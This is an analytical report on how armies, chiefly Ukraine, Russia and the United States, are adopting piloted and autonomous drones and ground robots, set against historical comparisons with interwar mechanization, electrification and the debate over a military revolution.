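People steer nearly all of these drones and ground robots, so the figures for them are almost useless for measuring autonomy. The most specific public estimate of AI guidance dates from 2025, when Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, out of nearly two million, or about half a percent. The share has almost certainly risen since then. Noone writes that both sides increasingly use autonomous aerial drones, but there seems to be no reliable count for 2026.

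Most AI guidance works during the last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area and picks a target, and the software keeps the drone on course if the signal fails. Such a drone is only semi-autonomous, so an army could put this kind of guidance in every drone it owns without having any autonomous weapons.

Armies turned to this software mainly because of jamming. It can guide a drone to its target even if the drone loses its link in the last seconds before impact. It also lets less skilled pilots hit moving targets.

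Autonomy is only one answer to jamming. From 2024 both armies also used drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and which radio jamming cannot block. For ground robots, Ukraine relies mostly on Starlink, the American satellite internet service. Both methods keep a person in control, so heavier jamming does not have to lead to more autonomous weapons. An army will probably choose whatever is cheapest and easiest to get, which in 2026 was often fiber-optic cable.

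According to CSIS, Russia's military rates its software for processing images and sound as somewhere between a working prototype and a system proven in use. The military has used AI mostly to recognize targets and guide drones at the end of their flight. In 2025 it began systematically collecting drone video, flight data and strike results, partly to train better models. Russian military doctrine leaves formal authority over decisions with commanders, although doctrine is weak evidence of what happens once a drone has lost its signal.

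Autonomy has advanced more slowly on the ground, where a robot has to deal with craters, mud and wreckage. Even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross this terrain, according to Noone. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects Ukrainian engineers to solve the problem eventually. For now, software on armed ground robots mostly helps the operator. The Ukrainian company DevDroid, for example, has added a system that detects people and movement at longer range, the Lowy Institute reports.

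### Signals, weather and parts

Because people steer the robots, a lost connection can stop them. Starlink gave Ukraine a large advantage after February 2026, when the company blocked the Russian military's use of its terminals. But Ukraine does not control Starlink, and a worldwide failure in July 2025 cut the service along the whole front for about two and a half hours. Noone says Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to jam the system. Tollast thinks Ukraine's progress with ground robots depends on keeping a reliable link.

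Bad weather grounds small drones or blinds their cameras. In November 2025 Russian soldiers on motorcycles and in battered cars drove into Pokrovsk in thick fog, which hid them from Ukrainian drones. An army that relies on drones for most of its strikes is therefore much weaker on some days than on others, which a yearly average does not show.

The supply of drones and robots is vulnerable too. Ukraine makes 95 percent of its army's drones, according to ForUA, but it depends on China for many of the parts. Kushniarou told Euromaidan Press that a unit relying on one or two robot makers can be left with nothing if a Russian missile hits the factory or a Chinese shipment fails to arrive.

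Buying from many makers spreads that risk but makes repairs much harder. Soldiers estimate that the army uses close to 200 models of ground robot. The German army had a similar problem in 1941, when it invaded the Soviet Union with about 2,000 types of vehicle. Ukraine's 93rd Brigade limits itself to ten models and fits them with a control board of its own design, so at least the electronics match.

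Paperwork delays repairs as well. Olexiy Severin, the finance director of a company that makes a heavy ground robot called the Ravlyk, said units find it harder to buy a spare battery than a new robot, because the battery needs more approvals. His company replaces wheels at its own expense so that a repair takes a week instead of a month.

### Crews, technicians and instructors

Most units also have too few people with the skills that ground robots require. Basic models often arrive without night cameras or a Starlink terminal, so technicians have to modify nearly every machine before use. The army has few experienced instructors because it also needs them at the front, and tactics go out of date in about six months. Severin said that ground robot operators had no equivalent of the simulators that aerial drone pilots can practice on.

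Inexperience has led to losses of ground robots. Kushniarou described operators who sent supply robots along the same route for half a year, which made the robots easy for Russian drones to find and destroy. A soldier from the 93rd Brigade with the call sign Electric said the army had expanded so quickly that it had no doctrine for ground robots, only the experience of a few successful units.

Operators can still be in danger even though they work at a distance. Russian forces use drones to hunt systematically for Ukrainian drone pilots, according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. Losing a trained pilot can hurt a unit more than losing dozens of drones, which factories can replace within days.

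Robots may still save many lives. According to Euromaidan Press, the General Staff credits them with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent. The General Staff has an interest in reporting a high figure, and the estimate requires guessing how many soldiers would have died on supply runs they never made. But even a much smaller reduction would matter to an army this short of soldiers.

### Motorcycles, donkeys and long walks

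Drones have made part of the war robotic, but they have also made troop movement near the front less mechanized. Trucks and armored carriers attract attacks, so soldiers there often use motorcycles or walk. Bidochko cites documented cases of soldiers having to walk up to 25 kilometers to reach or leave their positions. Motorized infantry in the 1960s would have ridden most of that distance.

Some Russian units have gone back to using pack animals. In February 2025, photographs of donkeys with Russian troops appeared online. Viktor Sobolev, a retired general on the Russian parliament's defense committee, defended using them to carry ammunition, arguing that it was better to lose a donkey than two men in a vehicle. There is no sign that either army uses animals on a large scale, so this does not reverse mechanization. It does show that an army can lose the use of motor vehicles in areas where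 the enemy can see and hit every one.

Ground robots compete with these older methods. A donkey can carry perhaps 50 to 80 kilograms and needs no radio link, while a robot can carry several times as much but needs an operator, a battery and a satellite terminal. Where robots are scarce or the signal is bad, a donkey may be the better choice, just as mules were on mountain paths long after armies had bought trucks.

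### Russia's uncrewed systems branch

In autumn 2025, Putin ordered the creation of a separate branch of the Russian armed forces for uncrewed systems. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects the reform to produce about 190 battalions, most of them with aerial drones.

The service believes the main purpose is to give the many drone units improvised during the war common training, tactics and central oversight. Most of the battalions will serve inside the ground forces, airborne forces and naval infantry. Russia is thus giving drones their own branch while also keeping drone units under the command of ordinary formations, two arrangements that armies between the world wars usually treated as alternatives.

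The branch would still be small in headcount. If 190 battalions averaged 400 soldiers each, they would total 76,000, about 5 percent of Russia's authorized strength of 1.5 million active troops. Yet if Ishtuganov is right, drones already carry out most Russian fire missions.

Russia gives ground robots a lower priority than aerial drones and boats. Estonian intelligence finds that its plans for ground robot units are less developed, and that engineer troops use most of the existing robots, largely to find, lay and clear mines. The navy, by contrast, is forming attack boat units in every fleet, and the Baltic Fleet already has a regiment that is still receiving its crews and equipment.

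Russia also plans to train a million drone specialists by 2030 and to teach drone courses in 75 percent of its schools. Like earlier official targets, these may prove too high. But the plan would add people, who have been scarcer than drones for much of this war, and even a third of a million specialists would be far more than 190 battalions could employ. The Estonian service expects the pace to depend on how long the war lasts and how it ends.

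## 2023–2026: adoption in armies outside the Ukraine war

After Germany defeated France in June 1940, the United States watched the war for almost eighteen months before joining it. In that time its army grew from two brigades with tanks to five armored divisions. By December 2026, the American military had watched Russia and Ukraine fight for almost five years. It had set several numerical targets for uncrewed systems and had missed the first by a wide margin.

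The United States went to war with Iran in 2026, but it fought mostly from the air, so its ground forces faced little of the pressure that led Ukrainian brigades to adopt robots.

### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to counter China's military buildup with large numbers of cheap drones. The goal was to deliver "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems to troops by August 2025 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024).

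Only hundreds of Replicator's drones had arrived by the deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* (2025). The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, and some members of Congress complained that they could not find out what the program was doing. T.S. Allen, who had run its first phase, told a panel that he still counted it as "sort of, mission accomplished" because thousands more drones were on contract (Aviation Today, 2025), although the goal was to field them. Defenders also told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had changed how the Pentagon buys new systems.

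Most of the delivered drones were Switchblades, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). A Switchblade circles until its operator picks a target, so a program for autonomous systems mostly delivered weapons that a person aims. Each Switchblade cost about $100,000, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000 but carry smaller warheads and fly less far.

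Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that procedure had held the program back. It had no budget of its own and used the services' money, so the services made it use their existing contracts. A committee of officers from the different services chose the drones. One office then managed the Switchblade as an aircraft while another managed it as a munition.

### Drones for every squad

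In July 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the services to buy small drones faster. His order let field commanders buy them directly and treated them as consumable supplies, like ammunition, rather than as aircraft. It also called for every army squad to have small attack drones by the end of September 2026. Less than two weeks before that deadline, officials still described this as an aim, according to *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (Sampson, 2026).

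The target was small by Ukrainian standards. A light infantry battalion has 27 rifle squads. If all 31 of the American army's active maneuver brigades had three such battalions, one drone per squad would take about 2,500 drones. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 a day, by Steckler's figures, so it would use 2,500 in about seven hours.

A larger effort, the Drone Dominance Program, aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. Soldiers fly competing companies' drones in a series of trials called Gauntlets. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the first trial led to orders for about 30,000 drones and that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 after the second. Together, these are less than half of the target. The fourth and last trial probably cannot start before autumn 2027, which leaves factories little time to deliver.

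The drones improved faster than orders for them grew. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 kilometers. About half a year later, all eleven models in the second Gauntlet's long-distance test reached 15. A Ukrainian design, entered with a British partner, won the first trial by more than ten points. By buying such designs, the United States could benefit from some of what Ukraine had learned without fighting the war itself.

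Official totals can make deliveries of autonomous weapons look larger than they are. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 "autonomous" and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East that year. But more than 24,000 were defenses against drones, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The rest were about 1,300 one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit, and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

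LUCAS, one of the attack drones, is the best American example of fast adoption. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, copied the design from Iran's Shahed and won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. The drone was in combat less than a year later. It was cheap, it did a job that another country had already shown to be useful, and commanders in the Middle East wanted it.

| Program | Target | Due | Position by December 2026 |
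|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Thousands of autonomous systems in service | August 2025 | Missed, with hundreds delivered |
| Hegseth's 2025 order | Attack drones in every army squad | September 2026 | Still an aim two weeks before the deadline |
| Drone Dominance | More than 200,000 small drones | 2027 | Orders for 30,000, plans for 60,000 more |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | A working command | October 2027 | Awaiting legislation and money |

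Funding is uncertain too. The Pentagon gave autonomous systems their own line for the first time in its fiscal 2026 budget request, seeking $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aircraft and $210 million, less than 2 percent, for ground vehicles. In October 2026 Hegseth sought another $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). He wanted Congress to provide it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The start-up money for the new command is also supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, whose passage was in doubt in late October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). The 1928 plan for a permanent American mechanized force also depended on money that Congress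 had not yet voted, and Congress never provided it.

### One battalion closed, several commands announced

The US Army decided to close a specialized drone battalion in the 173rd Airborne Brigade less than a year after creating it, according to *The Army shut down a specialized drone unit* (Sampson, 2026). The battalion was to become ordinary airborne infantry again after an exercise in Germany in September 2026. *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a letter in which three senators and a congressman, from both parties, objected to the closure.

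The U.S. Army's reason for not creating a drone branch was that drones belong at every level, not in one designated unit. MacArthur made a similar choice about tanks in 1931, and they didn't get their own branch until 1940. The lack of a branch may matter less for drones, because a squad can carry one in a backpack without giving up its rifles. But a soldier who flies drones as a second job will probably be worse at it than a full-time pilot, and Ukrainian pilots take about three months to become even minimally effective.

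Pentagon leaders, by contrast, were centralizing authority over drones. In July 2026 Hegseth created an office that took powers over drone programs from the military services (Scanlon 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). A Senate committee had proposed a four-star command for robot warfare in June (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth announced his own version in September and promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). To fit that description, the shift would have to be faster than the Army's formation of five armored divisions in 1940 and 1941.

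Vincent reports that each service is to introduce job categories for autonomous systems, so that people can make a career in them. This may be the most durable part of the plan. Between the wars, by contrast, American tank officers had to seek promotion from infantrymen and cavalrymen.

The Army also ordered a command for autonomous systems on October 1 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). The command was an existing headquarters, Futures and Concepts Command, under a new name (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve to industry*). The Army created new formations to test autonomous warfare too (Federal News Network, 2026, *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare*). It had spent well over a decade trying to automate supply trucks when its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that if a sidewalk delivery robot could carry goods from one place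 to another, the Army could surely work out how to do it.

### Eight barriers, then and now

Steckler's paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026, uses autonomous drones as a case study and sorts what slows their adoption into eight categories. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, drew on his service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, defense companies and universities. His evidence consists of examples, which show that each barrier exists but not how many years of delay each one causes.

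| Barrier | American example today | Did interwar armies face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough computing power | Yes, with engines, tracks and armor |
| Cultural inertia | Pilots treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Yes, infantrymen did the same with tanks |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed one Switchblade | Yes, American law gave all tanks to the infantry |
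| Political obstacles | Congress has stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Yes, towns fought to keep their horse regiments |
| Industrial challenges | Factories need Chinese batteries and parts | Germany did, the United States hardly |
| Testing | Officials must check how software behaves in combat | Partly, but a crew could correct a tank's mistakes |
| Integration | Units need training, radio frequencies and clear airspace | Yes, tanks needed infantry and guns beside them |
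| Oversight | A commander must approve the use of force | Hardly, since every tank had a crew |

Steckler's best example of culture, from his own service, is the Army's pairing of drones with Apache attack helicopters. The Army tried this in Iraq in 2006, and the brigade's commander said it raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army permanently paired the Apache with the Shadow, an aging reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could, so units began deploying without it. But the Army kept the program until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

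General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, said in 2016 that he didn't want more drones because "you get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." John Herr had the same fear for his horse regiments in 1938. But the Shadow also fits Kuo's account of the British tank enthusiasts, because the Army persisted with a new method after its own trials had gone badly. Officers who win promotion by reporting success will tend to be too slow both to accept good machines and to drop bad ones.

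American industry is now a barrier to adoption, whereas in the 1930s its factories could build the vehicles once Congress paid. The United States restricts Chinese parts in its weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this made American drones "literally 100 times more expensive". Higher wages also add to the cost of American drones. A Ukrainian drone company pays its average worker about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

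Officials can remove testing by order more easily than any other barrier to adoption, but perhaps they should be most reluctant to do so. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent. Ukraine has shortened approvals from a year or two to as little as two weeks, which it can do because a failed quadcopter costs little and soldiers stop using it. Approving a large aircraft that chooses its own targets that quickly would be much riskier.

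Steckler thinks a war with a power such as China would quickly remove the political and bureaucratic barriers but not the shortage of parts. The record of 1939 to 1945 supports him, since governments created armored divisions by decree but then had to wait for trucks, fuel and ships.

### Why decision aids spread first

Software that helps officers make decisions has spread faster than drones that steer themselves. The American military's targeting system, Maven, combines images and other intelligence to propose targets. An official at the agency that analyzes satellite imagery said recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran.

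This fiftyfold increase in one task required no new aircraft. Steckler points out that it brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting, so it does not mean that the military became fifty times as effective. It does show how much easier it is to install a program at a headquarters, which has power, cooling and a network, than on a quadcopter, which has to lift everything it carries.

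According to Steckler, recognition software small enough to run on a drone performs roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory version. Drones also lack training data: the self-driving car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of recorded driving from the places where its cars operate, but nobody has anything similar for the next battlefield. Large aircraft have room for better computers and sensors. Steckler therefore expects the Army to end up with many cheap drones flown by people and far fewer large autonomous ones. If he is right, autonomous systems will make up a small part of the equipment even in a military that has adopted them successfully.

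AI has kept improving quickly since he wrote, and lighter chips could narrow the gap between the AI available at headquarters and the AI a drone can carry. But better software alone will not give armies the batteries, pilots and radio frequencies they need.

### China's factories and Britain's percentages

China has the strongest drone industry of any country watching the war. Its companies hold more than 80 percent of the world drone market, and Steckler puts their share of the American commercial market at 90 percent. But the Chinese military doesn't publish how many drones its units have, and it has not fought a major war since 1979. Industrial strength was a poor guide to how soon armies mechanized between the world wars, but it is better evidence of how fast China could expand its drone force once its leaders decided to. China is also reportedly training soldiers to deceive enemy AI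 and corrupt its data, so any army that plans to use autonomous weapons against China should expect countermeasures.

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 suggested a target mix of "20-40-40" for the army, with 20 percent crewed platforms, 40 percent reusable machines such as drones that survive many missions, and 40 percent consumables. The consumables include shells and missiles as well as one-way drones, so the uncrewed 80 percent is not a robotic share comparable to the quarter that General Carter had imagined in 2020. A measure that counts shells would also class the armies of 1918 as mostly uncrewed. The 40 percent for reusable machines is more informative, though the army could reach it without removing any soldiers from its infantry.

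### Laws, talks and company limits

Armies met few legal or moral restraints when they replaced horses with engines, and nobody campaigned against trucks. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, and in 1932 President Herbert Hoover proposed that every country abolish them, but the disarmament conference in Geneva failed to reach an agreement. Autonomous weapons face many more objections, because a machine that picks its own targets takes over a decision that people have always made.

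The main American rule, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, and it leaves "appropriate" undefined. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the deputy secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent. The Trump administration kept the directive in force but required an update by September 2026. The directive binds the people who develop and field weapons, but their superiors can rewrite it without approval from Congress or any other country.

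The law of armed conflict is harder to change. It already obliges commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon they use, including autonomous ones. It works partly through rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire. Pilots told Steckler they waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A drone that must wait an hour for permission loses most of the advantage of fast software. Governments can loosen these rules in a larger war, however, so the delay could shrink.

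Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any participating military power can block a ban. Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls such weapons "politically unacceptable", asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and one would bind only the countries that joined it. The talks put political pressure on governments but do not yet prevent any army from buying autonomous weapons.

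The American and Chinese leaders also discussed human control of AI in November 2026. According to China's account of the meeting, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement. It therefore binds neither country, and it is vague enough to permit a weapon that chooses its own targets after an officer has approved the mission.

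An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can set conditions on how an army uses it and withdraw access, whereas truck makers had no say in how interwar armies used the trucks they had bought. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google did not renew the contract. Google lifted its ban on AI for weapons in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed Pentagon contracts without the restrictions that Anthropic had demanded, and both faced criticism and resignations.

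Such terms bind the military only while it depends on that supplier, and this dispute suggests that it can usually find another. They also have little effect on small drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for about $300, and drones on both sides of the war carry Nvidia processors, which Russia gets through gray-market dealers. Suppliers' limits therefore mainly affect the large AI models that headquarters use, although those have spread faster than autonomous drones.

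## The dispute over whether mechanization is the right comparison

Forecasters could compare autonomous weapons with several earlier technologies, and their choice greatly affects the forecast. Large European armies took more than forty years after 1914 to replace the horse. Submarines spread much faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. If AI follows the same pattern as electricity, its main military effects may not arrive until the 2050s.

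Some researchers expect slow change and others fast change. A few think the machine is the wrong thing to compare, because money, politics and the skill of armies determine how much a weapon matters.

### Forty years for electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI with electricity because they consider both general-purpose technologies. Such a technology keeps improving for decades, has many different uses, and yields its full benefits only after other technologies and organizations have adapted to it.

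Factory electrification shows why this takes time. In the nineteenth century, one steam engine typically drove all the machines in a factory through shafts and belts. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganized the work, so American industry did not benefit fully until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

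Armed forces were slow to adopt new technology too. The British fleet had radio by 1900, but Germany did not equip its whole air force with it until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio, partly because senior officers at sea saw it as a threat to their authority. Forces also needed many more technicians. By May 1945 the British army's corps for repairing electrical and mechanical equipment had 158,000 members.

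Ding and Dafoe conclude that a country needs a wide base of engineers and factories, not just a few brilliant specialists. In 1904, Russia became the first country to jam enemy radio in combat. Yet ten years later, one of its two armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only twenty-five telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. Russia kept up with Britain much better in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills.

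On this basis, they expect AI's greatest military effects only after "a long period of gestation", which could last until around the 2050s. They also expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence and supply than in weapons. Early forecasters of electrical warfare imagined death rays and overlooked radio. Even Bradley Fiske, who led much of the US Navy's electrification, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

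The 2050 date depends heavily on when one starts and stops counting. Ding and Dafoe add forty years to the early 2010s, when the current wave of AI began. But they also say that military electrification was not complete until the Second World War, about seventy years after the first industrial generators. Adding seventy years instead would give a date around 2080. They acknowledge that a single case proves little and that new technologies may now spread faster.

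Electricity may also be a poor guide to how quickly armies adopt any single weapon. An autonomous attack drone has one main use, as the submarine did, so armies might adopt it quickly even if they take decades to reorganize around AI. So far, though, software at headquarters has spread faster than autonomous drones, as Ding and Dafoe would have expected.

### Change by degrees

Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, thinks the new weapons used in Ukraine have produced less novel results. In Military Times' *Why New Tech Hasn't Revolutionized Warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he called the outcome "closer to evolution than revolution". Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their original tanks in the first year and a half of the war. But few people called the tank obsolete in 1943, when Germany lost 113 percent of the tanks it had at the start of the year, including some built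 to replace earlier losses.

Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, helped by drones, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred shells. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First, which he saw as a steady rise rather than a sudden jump. He attributes this to armies adapting, as soldiers spread out, dig in and hide, and Russia jams the satellite signals that guide Ukraine's American-made rockets.

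Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Biddle says Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, but workshops later repaired many of them. His artillery estimate relies on Ukraine's count of Russian casualties, which Ukraine has reason to exaggerate. It also stops in August 2023, before small attack drones became as common as they later were. Casualties per shell cannot show what happens when drones take over many of artillery's tasks.

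*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examines the use of larger drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which skill and supporting equipment matter more than the drone. Turkish drones did great damage in the battle for Idlib, Syria, in early 2020, but Turkish forces also jammed air defenses and located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones. Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when the Syrians stopped using phones and sent messages on paper.

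Later that year Azerbaijan did very well against Armenia with some of the same drones that defenders had shot down in Libya and Syria. Armenia's air defense missiles dated mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, and their crews lacked the necessary skills. Calcara and colleagues judged the supposed drone revolution "at least premature and possibly exaggerated".

Their study covers aircraft of more than 600 kilograms, so it provides little evidence about the much smaller drones that dominate the fighting in Ukraine. They found that small drones had little effect in Syria, but the rebel groups there did not fly thousands of them a day, as forces in Ukraine do.

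Greenwood, a retired US Marine colonel, thinks enthusiasts have exaggerated what drones achieve because so many small drones fail. Greenwood's *What Military Revolution?* cites an estimate that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones did not reach their targets in 2024. But if a drone costs $500 and four out of five fail, getting one to its target still takes only $2,500 worth of drones on average, though the crew's time may be the larger expense.

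### Cheap, accurate and numerous

*Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) bases its case for fast change on this kind of arithmetic. It says the world has entered an era of "precise mass", in which weapons are both accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers. Horowitz had just spent two years at the Pentagon working on new military capabilities.

Accurate weapons used to spread slowly because a country needed satellites or aircraft to find targets, expensive guided munitions to hit them, and trained people to connect the two. The United States kept a near monopoly on long-range precision strikes for about two decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Since then, commercial satellites, cheaper manufacturing and better software have made basic precision strikes possible for Ukraine, Iran and even the Houthi movement in Yemen. Horowitz and Schwartz reckon that Iran's Shahed attack drones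 are worth their cost even if only 10 or 20 percent get through.

*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, uses equations from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester to help explain why drones matter. In the best known, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of one weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. A force with twice as many weapons can therefore match an opponent whose weapons are each four times as effective. But the equation assumes that every weapon can find and hit the enemy, which is false when soldiers scatter and dig in, as Biddle describes.

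Even Horowitz and Schwartz write that cheap drones "will complement rather than fully substitute for existing capabilities". An enemy who cannot find a submarine or a stealth aircraft cannot overwhelm it with drones.

In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, says a revolution occurs when established methods of fighting stop working and armies that keep using them become "decisively noncompetitive". Western armies, for example, expect an air force that controls the sky to protect the troops below, but in Ukraine small drones can fly just above the ground whether or not either side controls the air above them.

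Critics reply that Ukraine relies on drones because it lacks aircraft and infantry. Zagorodnyuk agrees that these shortages sped up adoption but thinks richer armies will need drones too, and he points to the trouble that Iranian drones have caused American and Gulf forces. He reports that Ukraine's drone units have 20 percent of its troops and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. On those figures, the average drone soldier would cause sixteen times as many casualties as the average soldier in other units. But many soldiers in those other units drive trucks, treat the wounded or guard positions, so the casualties they cause are a poor measure of their work.

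In *The future of war is the future of society*, on the blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith makes the simpler argument that soldiers become more expensive as incomes rise, while machines become cheaper. In 2013 he used this reasoning to predict that autonomous drones might replace infantry. Many people scoffed, and in 2025 he declared the prediction "utterly vindicated". Drones now dominate much of the battlefield, but people still steer nearly all of them and infantry still hold the trenches. Smith also notes that earlier military technologies, such as cannon and muskets, existed for a century or more before the largest wars fought with them, which fits slow change better than fast change.

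Enthusiasts sometimes compare people who doubt drones with Haig, who defended the well-bred horse. The comparison shows that officers can misjudge a machine, but it doesn't show which machine will succeed, and Britain's interwar tank enthusiasts made serious mistakes too. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, likens drone swarms to the German blitzkrieg, the fast armored campaigns of 1939 to 1941. But Fried doubts that aerial drones will remain decisive as defenses against them improve.

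### The price of war and the skill of armies

The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that greater speed, range or accuracy rarely gives a country a lasting advantage. In their view, a technology revolutionizes war when it lowers the economic or political cost of fighting, so that a country can keep fighting longer. In the thirteenth century, a knight's equipment cost about £32, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. In the early fifteenth century, an archer's bow, sword and armor cost £1 6s. 8d., so at these prices a ruler could equip 24 archers for the cost of one knight.

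New military technology can also ruin the country that buys it. In 1553 the Republic of Siena began building walls strong enough to resist cannon. When its enemies invaded the next year, the walls were only half finished and Siena had no money left for a relief army.

Mechanization does only moderately well on this test, because mechanized armies needed so much fuel, parts and shipping. Drones that cost little and keep some soldiers out of danger might do better. Large autonomous aircraft might fail the test even if they worked perfectly.

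Forecasting is difficult because both sides may get the cheaper weapon. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article on uncrewed warfare, predicts that machines will make wars "easier to start, harder to finish, and just as messy". In that case, drones could become very common without helping anyone win. A country may also learn how a new technology changes the cost of war only after fighting a long one.

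In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) argue that drones look dominant because the armies facing them fight badly. They quote the historian Jeremy Black's remark that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". On this account, medieval knights dominated because the Roman institutions that trained disciplined foot soldiers had collapsed. The Swiss later beat the knights with pikes, an ancient weapon, by training infantry to hold together in dense formations.

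Salinas and LeVay say Russia likewise failed to coordinate its tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft in 2022. The front then stopped moving, which gave drones fixed targets and their pilots safe places to work. They argue that a better army would keep moving and drive the pilots away, so drones would be only "deadly nuisances". In 2025 they had called drones a military revolution, but they changed their minds after Salinas read widely in military history for a doctoral exam.

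Salinas and LeVay's theory does not explain why Ukraine also finds it so hard to move large forces. Drones may be part of the cause, since Zagorodnyuk counts the growing difficulty of maneuver among the changes they have helped bring about. Movement is still sometimes possible, and an essay from the Hoover Institution points to Ukraine's rapid advance into Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Salinas and LeVay concede that they may have judged Russia too quickly and that no two large forces with drones have yet fought each other before either could dig in, so their main prediction remains untested.

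*Achieving Breakthrough* (Dougherty, 2026) begins instead with 1914, when European armies designed to move went to war and were digging trenches within months. If that is the better parallel, drones resemble the machine guns and artillery that stopped those armies. The modern equivalent of the tank would be whatever gets armies moving again, and it may not exist yet.

### Seven differences between engines and drones

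None of these arguments settles whether adoption will be faster than mechanization was, partly because piloted drones and autonomous weapons do not differ from tanks and trucks in the same ways.

| Feature | Effect on speed, compared with mechanization | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | Faster | Strong for small drones, weak for large autonomous aircraft |
| Lifespan of a design | Faster in war, possibly slower in peace | Strong in war, thin in peace |
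| Copying by software update | Faster for autonomous weapons | Weak |
| Civilian industry | Faster for countries that can get the parts | Moderate |
| Countermeasures | Slower for any one model, unclear overall | Strong that they work, weak on their total effect |
| Crews | Similar for piloted drones, faster if autonomy works | Good for piloted drones, almost none for autonomous ones |
| Muscle or judgment | Slower for autonomous weapons | Moderate |

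**Unit cost.** An army can now test thousands of small drones for the price of one modern tank, whereas Britain could barely afford its experimental tanks around 1930. The Hoover Institution essay predicts that the attacker's cost advantage will shrink. Defenders have had to fire $4 million missiles at $50,000 drones, but Ukraine now also uses a $3,000 interceptor called the Sting. But the Sting is itself a drone, so defending with it still adds to the number of uncrewed systems.

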